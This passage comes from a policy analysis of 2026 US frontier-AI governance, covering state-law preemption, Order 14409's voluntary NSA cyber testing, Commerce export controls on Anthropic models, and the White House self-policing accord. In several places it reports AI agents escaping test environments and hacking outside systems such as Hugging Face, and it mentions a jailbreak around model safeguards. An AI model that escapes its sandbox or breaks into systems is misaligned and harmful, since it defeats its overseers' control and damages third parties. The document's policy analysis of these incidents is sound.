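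The statement was still a proposal in late November. Even a final version would have little bearing on frontier safety, because SB 53 and its counterparts don't dictate what a model outputs. The statement could also increase federal regulation of AI companies, contrary to what Trump wanted. Moriarty notes that a future commission could use the same reasoning to hold companies to other implied promises, such as keeping users' data secure.

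### The March 2026 framework

The White House released its legislative framework on 20 March 2026. It asked Congress for a national AI standard that would preempt some state laws but leave states their powers over areas such as child protection, zoning, procurement and public services. It also asked for laws to protect children, prevent censorship and deal with the local effects of data centers, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). That summary does not mention testing, auditing or incident reporting by frontier developers.

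The framework has a sounder legal basis than the executive actions because only Congress can do what it proposes. Axios called the four-page document more a list of priorities than a concrete plan, and doubted that Republicans could fit everything into one bipartisan bill. EPIC called it "light on protection." In June, leading members of both parties heavily criticized a bipartisan House draft that included a three-year freeze on state laws. The main House bill on frontier models, the FRONTIER Act, is more limited, and its Democratic sponsor now wants it to leave stronger state laws in place.

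### How much a patchwork costs

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues forcefully against state regulation in its *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026). It says that a company can't build fifty versions of the same model, so it has to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere. A large state such as California can therefore set policy for people who never voted for its legislators. R Street also argues that big companies can afford compliance more easily than start-ups, and that uncertainty about future rules may delay new products while China catches up. It counts more than 1,800 pending AI measures, mostly in the states, though it admits that some don't regulate anything.

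The best-known estimate of the cost of state AI laws comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies. In November 2025, its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, calculated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this would be extra tax revenue, on the theory that businesses would adopt AI faster and become more productive without state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

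Most of the $600 billion in savings depends on CCIA's assumption about how much state laws slow AI adoption, not on what companies spend on compliance. If the laws slow adoption half as much as CCIA assumes, that portion would fall by roughly half. The total is also little help in judging whether the laws are worth having, which depends on the harm they prevent. States enacted 131 of the 1,134 state AI bills CCIA counted in 2025, or about one in nine.

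R Street's argument also contains two complaints that conflict. If companies follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, they face one standard in practice, and the objection is that the wrong people wrote it. That is reasonable, but it isn't an objection to fragmentation. The patchwork argument is stronger for chatbots, hiring and lending, where state rules vary more than the three frontier laws do.

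Many state officials agree that a national law would be better but oppose preemption. In September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked Congress to require safety testing and incident reporting and to guarantee that states could keep their own AI laws, according to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026). This would do little for companies that want one predictable set of rules.

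### The Utah letter and the Republican split

The administration's most effective tool against state AI laws so far has not depended on a legal argument. In the 2026 session, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, introduced HB 286. The bill resembled California's SB 53, with the same computing threshold and reporting deadline, but it also required child protection plans for large chatbots and let whistleblowers sue. A House committee approved it with no votes against.

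On 12 February, the White House told the majority leader of the Utah Senate in a one-page letter that the bill was "unfixable" and that the administration was "categorically opposed" to it. The letter gave no legal reasons, according to Roll Call. The bill then died in the state Senate. The order exempted child safety, so the White House could have asked Utah to keep the bill's child safety provisions and drop the rest.

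A letter like this works only on legislators who care what the president thinks. Illinois passed a stricter bill a few months later. Its Democratic sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, told the Associated Press that Illinois was "pretty independent." Almost every Republican in the state's legislature voted for the bill.

Trump, Cruz and Scalise see state AI laws as a threat to economic growth and to the US position in the race with China, and Trump adds that some states want "woke AI." Fiefia also supports a national framework, but he wants Congress to debate and pass it. He argues, citing states' rights, that states should be free to protect people until Congress acts. R Street wants Congress to limit the states but opposes the FTC's attempt to police model outputs. These Republicans agree more on having a national standard than on who may impose it or whether states must wait for it.

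In June, Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers, together representing 42 states, signed a letter opposing the three-year freeze in the House draft. A week later he beat Dan McCay, a sitting Republican state senator, in a primary with 69.5% of the vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The result is weak evidence of what Republican voters think about AI, because many things affect state primaries, but it does suggest that a Utah Republican can defy the White House on AI and still win. It also makes Fiefia the Republican nominee for a seat in the state Senate, where HB 286 died.

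## Government testing of models before release

The federal government tests frontier models before release only when their developers agree to it. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, has tested models on that basis since 2024. In June 2026, Trump signed an order creating a second process, led by the National Security Agency (NSA), that covers only hacking ability. The order was an odd step for an administration that was trying to stop states from regulating the same companies. Its main cause was a model that Anthropic unveiled in April.

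### CAISI's agreements

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before public release. Anthropic and OpenAI had made similar agreements in August 2024, under Biden, and CAISI has since renegotiated them to fit Trump's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

Developers often give CAISI a version of a model with its safeguards reduced or removed, because an ordinary version would refuse to write an attack program and the test would mostly measure how well it refuses. Experts from other agencies take part, and some of the work can happen in classified facilities, where testers can use secret information that no company has. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

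CAISI can't block a model. It says the agreements are meant to share information, encourage voluntary improvements and keep the government informed about what AI can do. Companies get expert testing in return. Microsoft's Natasha Crampton said testing helps the company stay ahead of risks such as AI-driven cyberattacks, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*.

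### What Claude Mythos changed

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of "zero-day" flaws, which are unknown to the software's maker and so have no patch, in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. One of the flaws had gone unnoticed for nearly thirty years, according to The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable*. Anthropic feared misuse, so it did not release the model to the public and instead gave selected organizations access through a program called Project Glasswing.

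Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) links Anthropic's Mythos to the change in the administration's approach and says that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber then added to the worry in Washington. The second model showed that Anthropic was not the only company whose models had these abilities, so the government could hardly count on every developer to hold back a dangerous model voluntarily.

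Hacking was also easier for the Trump administration to take up than loss of control or deception, because it fits the work of existing security agencies. An official could support testing models for hacking ability and still believe AI regulation is generally a mistake.

Some officials wanted extensive government review of models before release. They briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on a planned executive order, and Tom's Hardware reports that an early draft would have made review mandatory. According to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026), others in the administration publicly compared the idea to an "FDA for AI," referring to the agency that approves new drugs.

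### The order Trump pulled in May

By late May, the draft made testing voluntary. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May, and the White House had invited AI executives to the Oval Office for the occasion, but he called off the signing hours beforehand.

Lennett describes an overnight pressure campaign by Elon Musk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former Trump AI czar who still advised the president. Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted," using a term for people who expect AI to end in catastrophe. According to CBS News, Trump said he disliked parts of the draft and that, with the US leading China, he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead."

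The draft would have let developers give the government access to a model for up to 90 days before releasing it to anyone else. That can be longer than the gap between a company's releases. Anthropic launched its next models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, about two months after Mythos Preview. Chinese competitors would not have waited. The companies also feared that a voluntary system would later become mandatory.

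Trump signed a revised version in private on 2 June. According to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), it made two notable changes to the draft. It cut the period of government access from 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14. It also formally made the Secretary of Commerce one of the officials to be consulted, whereas the draft provided for consulting the head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of Commerce that houses CAISI, directly.

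Lennett also found the bar on mandatory licensing in both versions, though some reports treat it as new in June. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* reports that Sacks and Ryan Baasch, a White House economic adviser, had pushed for the bar. A source told Axios that Sacks also secured the 30-day limit and kept the process voluntary when others wanted it compulsory.

Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, thinks Sacks won the battle over timing but "lost the war when practically the same document was signed anyway." He seems right that the text changed little. But if the alternative was a mandatory review, Sacks and his allies had already won the more important argument before 21 May. It is unclear how much of the reversal was Sacks's doing, because Axios also reports that Trump was not keen on the earlier version.

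### What Order 14409 provides

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), Trump's order, gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks, 60 days to create a classified benchmark for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. A benchmark is a standard set of scored tests. A model that scores above a classified threshold is a "covered frontier model," regardless of how much computing was used to train it. A small model that hacks well could therefore be covered while a much larger one is not.

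The text is unclear about who decides. The three agencies are to "determine the threshold," in consultation with White House officials and Commerce, but the next sentence gives "such a determination" to the director of the NSA. "Such a determination" could mean setting the threshold or making the decision about a particular model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets it as both. Either way, an intelligence agency makes the final decision on a commercial product, a choice that the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls significant.

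The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. It would let a developer do three things:

- find out whether a model it is building is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, under rules to protect the developer's secrets;
- work with the government to choose "trusted partners" who get the model early, so that they can use it to secure critical infrastructure.

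The 30 days come before the developer releases the model to trusted partners. Many news reports wrongly say they come before public release. There is no limit on how long the partners then have exclusive access. The arrangement looks a lot like Project Glasswing, with the government helping to pick the members.

Another part of the order deals with the software flaws that these models find. Trump told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators, which would keep different teams from scanning the same software, check that reported flaws are real, and decide which patches should go out first. He also told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. This part of the order may prove the most useful, since an unpatched flaw stays dangerous however carefully officials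 tested the model that found it.

Nothing in the section on frontier models authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement." Officials therefore can't use this section as authority for such a requirement, but they keep any power they have under other laws. Defense One describes the provision as forbidding agencies to impose one, which is broader than the actual wording.

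### One model's path through the process

Suppose a developer has nearly finished a closed model, one whose weights it keeps private, and wants to release it to the public at the end of March 2027. If the developer cooperates fully, its calendar might look like this.

| Date in 2027 | What happens | What the developer may decline to do |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | The developer asks whether its model is covered | Ask at all |
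| 25 January | The NSA tells the developer that the model passed the threshold | Nothing, since this decision belongs to the NSA |
| 1 February | Government testers get access | Give access, or give it for the full 30 days |
| 22 February | Testers report that the model can break into a water utility's control systems | Fix the problem or delay the release |
| 1 March | The developer and officials agree on a list of trusted partners | Consult officials or accept their suggestions |
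| 3 March | Trusted partners start using the model | Release it to partners first |
| 31 March | The developer releases the model to the public | Wait for anyone's approval |

The order sets only the 30 days between 1 February and 3 March. It sets no deadline for the NSA's answer and no date for public release. Under the May draft, a full review starting on 1 February would have ended on 2 May.

A developer could decline everything and release its model in January without facing a penalty under the order. Its only binding duties on the day of release would come from state law, because California and New York would still require it to publish a transparency report.

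The row for 22 February matters most for safety, but the order doesn't address it. There is no passing grade, and neither side has to act on what the testers find.

### How voluntary it was in June

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department separately used export controls to restrict Mythos and Fable, two models Anthropic had launched that week. Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring a license before any foreign national could use them, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the letter reportedly followed a warning from another US company that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

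Lutnick relied on export control law, which the licensing clause in Order 14409 did not cover. Mondaq calls this novel because Commerce had not previously treated access to a model as an export.

Anthropic said that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow "jailbreak," a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments," according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models*. But it also said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute. Like Anthropic, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted the government to have this power but objected to how Commerce had used it.

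On 26 June, Lutnick exempted some trusted partners from the license requirement for Mythos 5. The shutdown lasted nineteen days, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026).

OpenAI, which was preparing GPT-5.6 at the time, agreed to start with a small preview. Officials would be "approving access customer by customer," CEO Sam Altman wrote in a staff memo quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI will initially only release ChatGPT 5.6 to government-approved customers*. Altman added that this was not OpenAI's preferred long-term arrangement. *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (Stan, 2026) reports that only about 20 vetted partners had access until the Commerce Department cleared the model for wide release in early July.

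De Mooy suspects that the labs complied because they thought resisting would hurt them more than complying. This fits the timing, since OpenAI began its preview two weeks after Anthropic's models became unavailable. The government's actions that month were much closer to licensing than anything in the order, and it acted without published rules.

### What has happened since the August deadline

The framework was due on 1 August. Two days later, a White House official said it was complete but would not disclose its contents or when companies would start using it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The benchmark and threshold are classified. Although the framework itself is unclassified, the official said that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it to everyone.

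The White House went through the framework on 4 August with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists those five and Google as participants. xAI, which had signed with CAISI in May, is not on the list. Taking part in the discussions doesn't commit a company to submit any particular model.

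Outsiders know the framework's contents mostly from people at the briefings, who spoke to reporters for Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. During the 30 days, the government would keep a model in a high-security environment, limit which employees can use it and log their access. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form. Testing a near-final model makes the results more relevant to what the public will get, but leaves less time to fix serious problems.

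The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). CAISI has also stopped publishing its assessments. De Mooy writes that the administration reportedly told it to stop within days of the June order, and in August Congress began asking about the halt. Outsiders therefore have little way of knowing how many models the government has tested since the June order, or what it found.

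CAISI is also poorly equipped to do more. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The administration hired and fired one director within days in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the center had no permanent head in November. The center has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

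In October, the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to science adviser Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with Commerce, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. AP reported that some people hoped the move would bring CAISI more influence and money, while others feared the White House would soften findings to please the industry. It would be easier to tell who was right if CAISI still published its results.

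### Criticism and the case for flexibility

Critics disagree about whether the process is too weak or too strong. Senator Bernie Sanders said that the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans." Representative Don Beyer, a Democrat who co-chairs the Congressional AI Caucus, objected that companies could still release powerful models without meaningful review, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, by contrast, called the idea that the process is voluntary a "continuing fiction" and warned that officials could use such orders to control other parts of AI development, including content. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worried that an administration could turn the process against companies it was in conflict with. Anthropic, which was suing the Pentagon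 at the time, was one such company.

The events of June give both camps some support. The government put heavy pressure on two companies that were already talking to it, but nothing in the order would have applied to a developer that did not share its model before release. A legal duty on every developer above a published threshold would address both complaints, but only Congress can create one.

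Semafor's *View* makes a good case for the administration's approach. It compares AI to airplanes in the 1920s, when people could fly but making flight safe would take decades more work. Nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe, so detailed public rules might only write today's ignorance into policy. On this view, the framework is meant to give the government an early look at what is coming, including hacking abilities it may want for itself and would keep secret anyway. A light process is also quick to change, which matters when the models change every few months.

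That is a strong argument for keeping the tests secret, but a much weaker one for hiding everything else. If the NSA published the tests, developers could train their models to do well or badly on them, and foreign governments would learn which abilities worry American officials. De Mooy, who accepts that review before release is reasonable in principle, points out that export rules have long included public thresholds, such as the length of encryption keys, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. The NSA could likewise name the kinds of ability that trigger a review without revealing how it measures them.

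Secrecy also gives some companies an advantage over others. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) reports that a coalition from the left and right wants the framework published, and that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. A large company that commented on the draft can plan around the rules, but a start-up may not know whether they apply to it. The choice of trusted partners raises a similar problem, because a bank or security firm with early access can use the best model before its competitors do. According to De Mooy, roughly 100 organizations had early access by August, with no published criteria for joining them.

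The Federation of American Scientists proposes two changes that would keep the benchmark classified. First, federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, would check the NSA's evaluations, because the NSA now both sets the standard and judges models against it. These centers already have secure facilities and take no money from the developers. Second, NIST would publish the qualifications for trusted partners. The extra check would add some time, but probably little compared with the 60 days that Trump cut from the draft.

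The lack of any stated consequence for a bad result is harder to defend as flexibility. Leaving the question open didn't spare companies from intervention in June. It meant that Anthropic and its customers lost two models overnight, with no defined way to get them back. The case for flexibility is that officials can't predict every finding, and a rigid rule might hold up a good model over a trivial flaw. De Mooy proposes that every review end in one of a few set outcomes, from release to restriction under a named law, with written reasons and a right of appeal. If the government ran out of time, the developer could release the model. Companies that dislike regulation might well prefer this to the current system.

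Openness would not fix the order's narrow focus on hacking. A model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking. The most capable models tend to be good at both, so the benchmark would probably identify most of them, but it would not measure the biological risk. CAISI can test for that risk under its own agreements, though it has far less money and political backing than the NSA.

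The benchmark also doesn't measure loss of control or deception, except where they involve hacking skill. By the time the framework was ready, OpenAI's models had already escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face. Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that lawmakers were calling the administration's strategy "ad-hoc." In October, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urged the administration to set federal safety standards and to test models more rigorously, including for their ability to escape developers' isolated test environments, according to Johnson (2026) in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*.

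## The White House accord and company self-policing

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the companies promise to police the safety of their own models. The agreement is voluntary and fits on one page. It covers more dangers than the hacking tests under Order 14409, but the companies and auditors they hire do the checking.

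The signing followed months of incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked into other organizations' systems. Earlier in September, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, had called on the leading companies to slow down, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman had also wanted to let safety measures catch up, according to Business Standard's *Trump, top tech firms sign accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump did not want a slowdown, and earlier on the day of the signing he promised to "never stifle the growth" of the technology.

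### Four layers of checks

The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the accord almost in full. Each company commits to four layers of controls and audits:

1. The company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models (alignment means how well a model's behavior matches what its developer intends). It does so during training and deployment, in "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats," and ensures that its models don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
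2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company deals with what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and best practices. They wrote that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

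If a company used software to flag any agent that connects to a computer outside its test environment, that software would belong to the first layer. The internal team would try to get past it, and the outside auditor would run its own trials and inspect the logs. The board committee would read both reports and, if the software had missed a connection, make sure that managers fixed it. But the auditor checks only that the controls operate "as intended" by the company, and nobody in this chain has to ask whether flagging connections is enough, or whether the company should be running such a dangerous test at all.

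The yearly audit that Illinois will require from 2028 has the same limitation, but the accord has none of the Illinois rules on the auditor's independence, access to documents and public reporting.

In one respect the companies promised more than the states require. The first layer is meant to prevent break-ins like the one at Hugging Face, which California's SB 53 may not even have required OpenAI to report. The list of risks is otherwise short. It omits theft of model weights, nuclear and radiological weapons, and AI that speeds up AI research, although the words "areas like" allow for other risks. It covers deception only under the general word "alignment."

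### Who signed and who didn't

The six signers were Amodei, Musk (for xAI), Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft's Satya Nadella, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, AMD's Lisa Su, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of Palantir attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

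Zuckerberg wrote afterwards that the leaders of "every major American lab" had made the commitment, in a post reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The leaders of Microsoft and Amazon, which both train their own large models, had not, so his claim is true only if those companies don't count as major labs.

That day, Trump also signed an order telling agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

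### What "morally binding" amounts to

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, but a constitution sets up institutions to enforce it and the accord does not. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports that the accord mentions no repercussions for a company that breaks it, that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators, and that they needn't publish the findings. The accord also sets no deadline for hiring an auditor, so a company could put it off indefinitely.

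Trump also suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" and said he would name someone within days to oversee the agreement, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). He did not say what powers they would have.

The promises could still carry some legal weight, because the federal ban on deceptive practices may apply to a company that breaks a public promise. A law firm's note, *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023), argued that the FTC could enforce an earlier set of White House commitments. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* raises the same possibility for the accord.

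FTC enforcement would work best for promises that are easy to check. It would be much easier to prove that a company had falsely claimed to have an outside auditor than to prove that its controls weren't "robust." The FTC also generally can't fine a company for a first deception. It obtains an order, and can seek fines only if the company violates it.

Cato likes the accord overall but worries that it leaves officials too much discretion. Nobody has said which agency decides whether controls are robust, or whether a clean audit protects a company from legal action. Officials might also use export controls again, as they did against Anthropic in June.

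State law is probably a firmer basis for enforcement. If a large developer copied the accord's promises into the safety framework it has to publish under SB 53, California could fine it for breaking them. The accord doesn't require any company to include the promises in its framework.

### The case for self-policing

Trump said that the companies "understand that they have to self-police" and that the Justice Department and the FBI regulate them automatically. David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Zuckerberg called the accord a starting point for industry-wide standards.

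Vice President JD Vance made the most developed argument. IANS's *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation* (2026) reports that in mid-September he had questioned why AI companies were asking the government to regulate them. After the White House meeting, he said that a company building something terrible should stop and build something good instead. He doubted that an AI version of the Food and Drug Administration would help, saying that most officials know far less about the technology than the people building it, and he warned against regulating "in the middle of a panic." He would rely on product liability, the FTC and the Justice Department, according to IANS's *Vance warns AI firms against liability shield*. He also opposed giving AI companies anything like Section 230, the 1996 law that protects websites from lawsuits over what their users post.

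That is a better argument than trusting the companies. A developer that expects to pay for the damage it causes has a reason to spend money on safety and can choose the methods that work. But courts award damages after the harm, and no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed many thousands of people. Vance's position is also hard to reconcile with the administration's campaign against state laws, because product liability in the United States is mostly state law, and state liability for catastrophic harm is one of the main things the White House wants to preempt.

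Cato adds that self-regulation can change as quickly as the models do, and that audits may find faults before anyone gets hurt. If something does go wrong, the audit records could help a court tell recklessness from an honest accident. This benefit depends on auditors writing candid reports and courts getting to see them.

OpenAI provided evidence for both sides of the self-policing debate within two days. On 28 September, it held back a model called Astra 6.1 because it had failed the company's own safety tests, as Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reports, which is how supporters hope self-policing will work. The next day, according to Basu, The New York Times revealed that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI had set up a board committee on safety in 2024, so it already had a version of the fourth layer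 when this happened.

### What the critics want instead

Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start." He told reporters that the technology "has very real risks" and that how to address them was "still under discussion."

Musk described the arrangement as "grading each other's homework," which he thought better than companies grading only their own. His description doesn't quite match the accord's text, which provides for an independent outside auditor and doesn't mention competitors. Companies could still run safety tests on each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. A rival has the expertise to find faults and a motive to look for them, but it may also be lenient with a competitor that will test its models next.

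Outside critics mostly objected that the accord was voluntary. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that anyone should put "so much faith in self-policing" after the hacking incidents. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told the Associated Press that only liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, called the accord "no substitute for hard law" in ABC News' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026). He noted that new generations of models now arrive only weeks apart.

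Board oversight also depends on who controls the board. Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so he can replace any director on the safety committee. Outside audits have a similar weakness if the company can hire a more agreeable auditor the next year.

The accord also does nothing about companies that haven't signed it. Cato asks what would happen if a new frontier lab ignored it. Courts might treat the four layers as the industry-wide standard of care, which would expose such a lab to lawsuits, but that could take years. Congress could instead require audits, as some of the pending bills would.

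### How companies kept their promises of 2023

The White House has tried voluntary commitments before. In July 2023, President Biden announced eight of them from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Nvidia joined that September, and by July 2024, 16 companies had signed on. Those 16 included every company that signed Trump's accord except xAI, or five of the six.

| | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
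|---|---|---|
| Outside scrutiny | Experts try to make models misbehave | An auditor checks the company's controls |
| Public reporting | A report on each significant new model | None |
| Theft of weights | Spending on security for unreleased weights | Not mentioned |
| Board oversight | None | Independent committee |
| Duration | Until regulations cover much the same issues | Not stated |

Trump's accord does more than the 2023 promises to establish who inside a company is responsible, but it gives the public less information. The 2023 promises are arguably still in effect, since no federal regulations have replaced them.

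*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a detailed scoring scheme to grade all 16 companies' compliance with the eight commitments, based on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, while the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

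A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights, because the researchers could grade only what companies made public, and companies have good reasons to keep security details private. But outsiders had no way to tell. The accord makes this problem worse because it includes no public reporting. Such promises also have limits. About a year after the study, models from OpenAI, which had the top score, broke into Hugging Face.

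### Safety cooperation and antitrust law

The promise to meet regularly on standards creates an antitrust problem, because most of the signatories compete with one another. The Sherman Act of 1890 bars agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts almost automatically condemn agreements to fix prices or cut output, but they weigh the benefits and harms of most others. A court would probably weigh the effects of an agreement between the labs to log everything their AI agents do, but an agreement not to train a larger model for six months would look much more like a cut in output.

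A good motive gives the companies limited protection under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court replied that arguments against competition itself should be made to Congress. Trump's signature doesn't protect the companies. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Court held that informal approval from federal officials gave oil companies no immunity for fixing prices.

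Amodei therefore asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Altman is right about much of this work, since a company can monitor its agents, hire an auditor or hold back a model without anyone's permission. The waiver matters for measures that a company won't take alone because its competitors would overtake it, and a slowdown is the clearest example.

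The lawsuit in that story shows that the risk is real. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued the four companies, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. The case looks difficult for the plaintiffs because *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) requires them to allege facts that suggest an actual agreement, and executives who say similar things in public may just hold similar views. The accord, signed eleven days after the suit was filed, is an actual agreement, but it doesn't limit what anyone may build or sell.

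The administration has shown little enthusiasm for closer cooperation. Vance said he wanted the big developers to compete rather than form "a sort of unified cartel against the American consumer." His concern is reasonable, because the largest companies could write safety standards that smaller competitors can't afford to meet.

Regulators could issue guidance instead of granting an antitrust waiver. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered a question on the subject opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance. In 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC announced that companies sharing technical information about cyber threats were unlikely to violate antitrust law. A similar statement on AI could cover incident reports and test methods, though probably not an agreement to slow AI development.

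### Since the signing

On 10 October, the Associated Press reported that the administration had yet to explain how the companies would prevent harm. Venture capitalists and founders at San Francisco's Tech Week were delighted with the hands-off approach. That same week, three OpenAI researchers said the company had fired them, and wrote that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work." This is only their side of the dispute, but the second layer depends on employees feeling free to report bad news. Unlike the California and Illinois laws, the accord does not protect whistleblowers.

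Some signatories have since made further promises abroad. On 9 November, OpenAI and Anthropic joined six countries and several other companies in the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, again without deadlines. Google and Meta did not sign. The White House accord is based on the idea that every company is responsible for its own technology. By contrast, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day after the Paris Call, says that no state, company or international organization can manage all the risks alone.

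The accord doesn't require companies to report progress, so outsiders can't easily tell which ones have hired an auditor or given an internal team real authority. The board committees should be easier to track, at least at Google, Meta and Nvidia, because publicly traded companies normally describe them in the statements they send shareholders before each annual meeting.

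## Control through contracts, chip exports and diplomacy

The Trump administration also steers frontier AI case by case, using powers that Congress mostly created for other purposes. It decides what federal agencies buy and which products companies may export, and it makes requests that companies find hard to refuse.

| Tool | What it affects | Who decides | Who can review it | Safety concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
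| Order 14319 | Political slant in models that agencies buy | Each agency | Contract appeals boards and courts | None of the main six |
| Supply-chain designation | Use of Anthropic's products in defense work | Defense Secretary | Federal courts | Military use and surveillance |
| Export controls on models | Foreign access to named models | Commerce Secretary | Courts, within narrow limits | Cyberattack |
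| Export controls on chips | China's supply of computing power | Commerce Secretary and president | Congress; courts, within narrow limits | Misuse by a foreign state |
| Cryptography request | Research on breaking encryption | NSA | Nobody, in practice | Cyberattack and theft |
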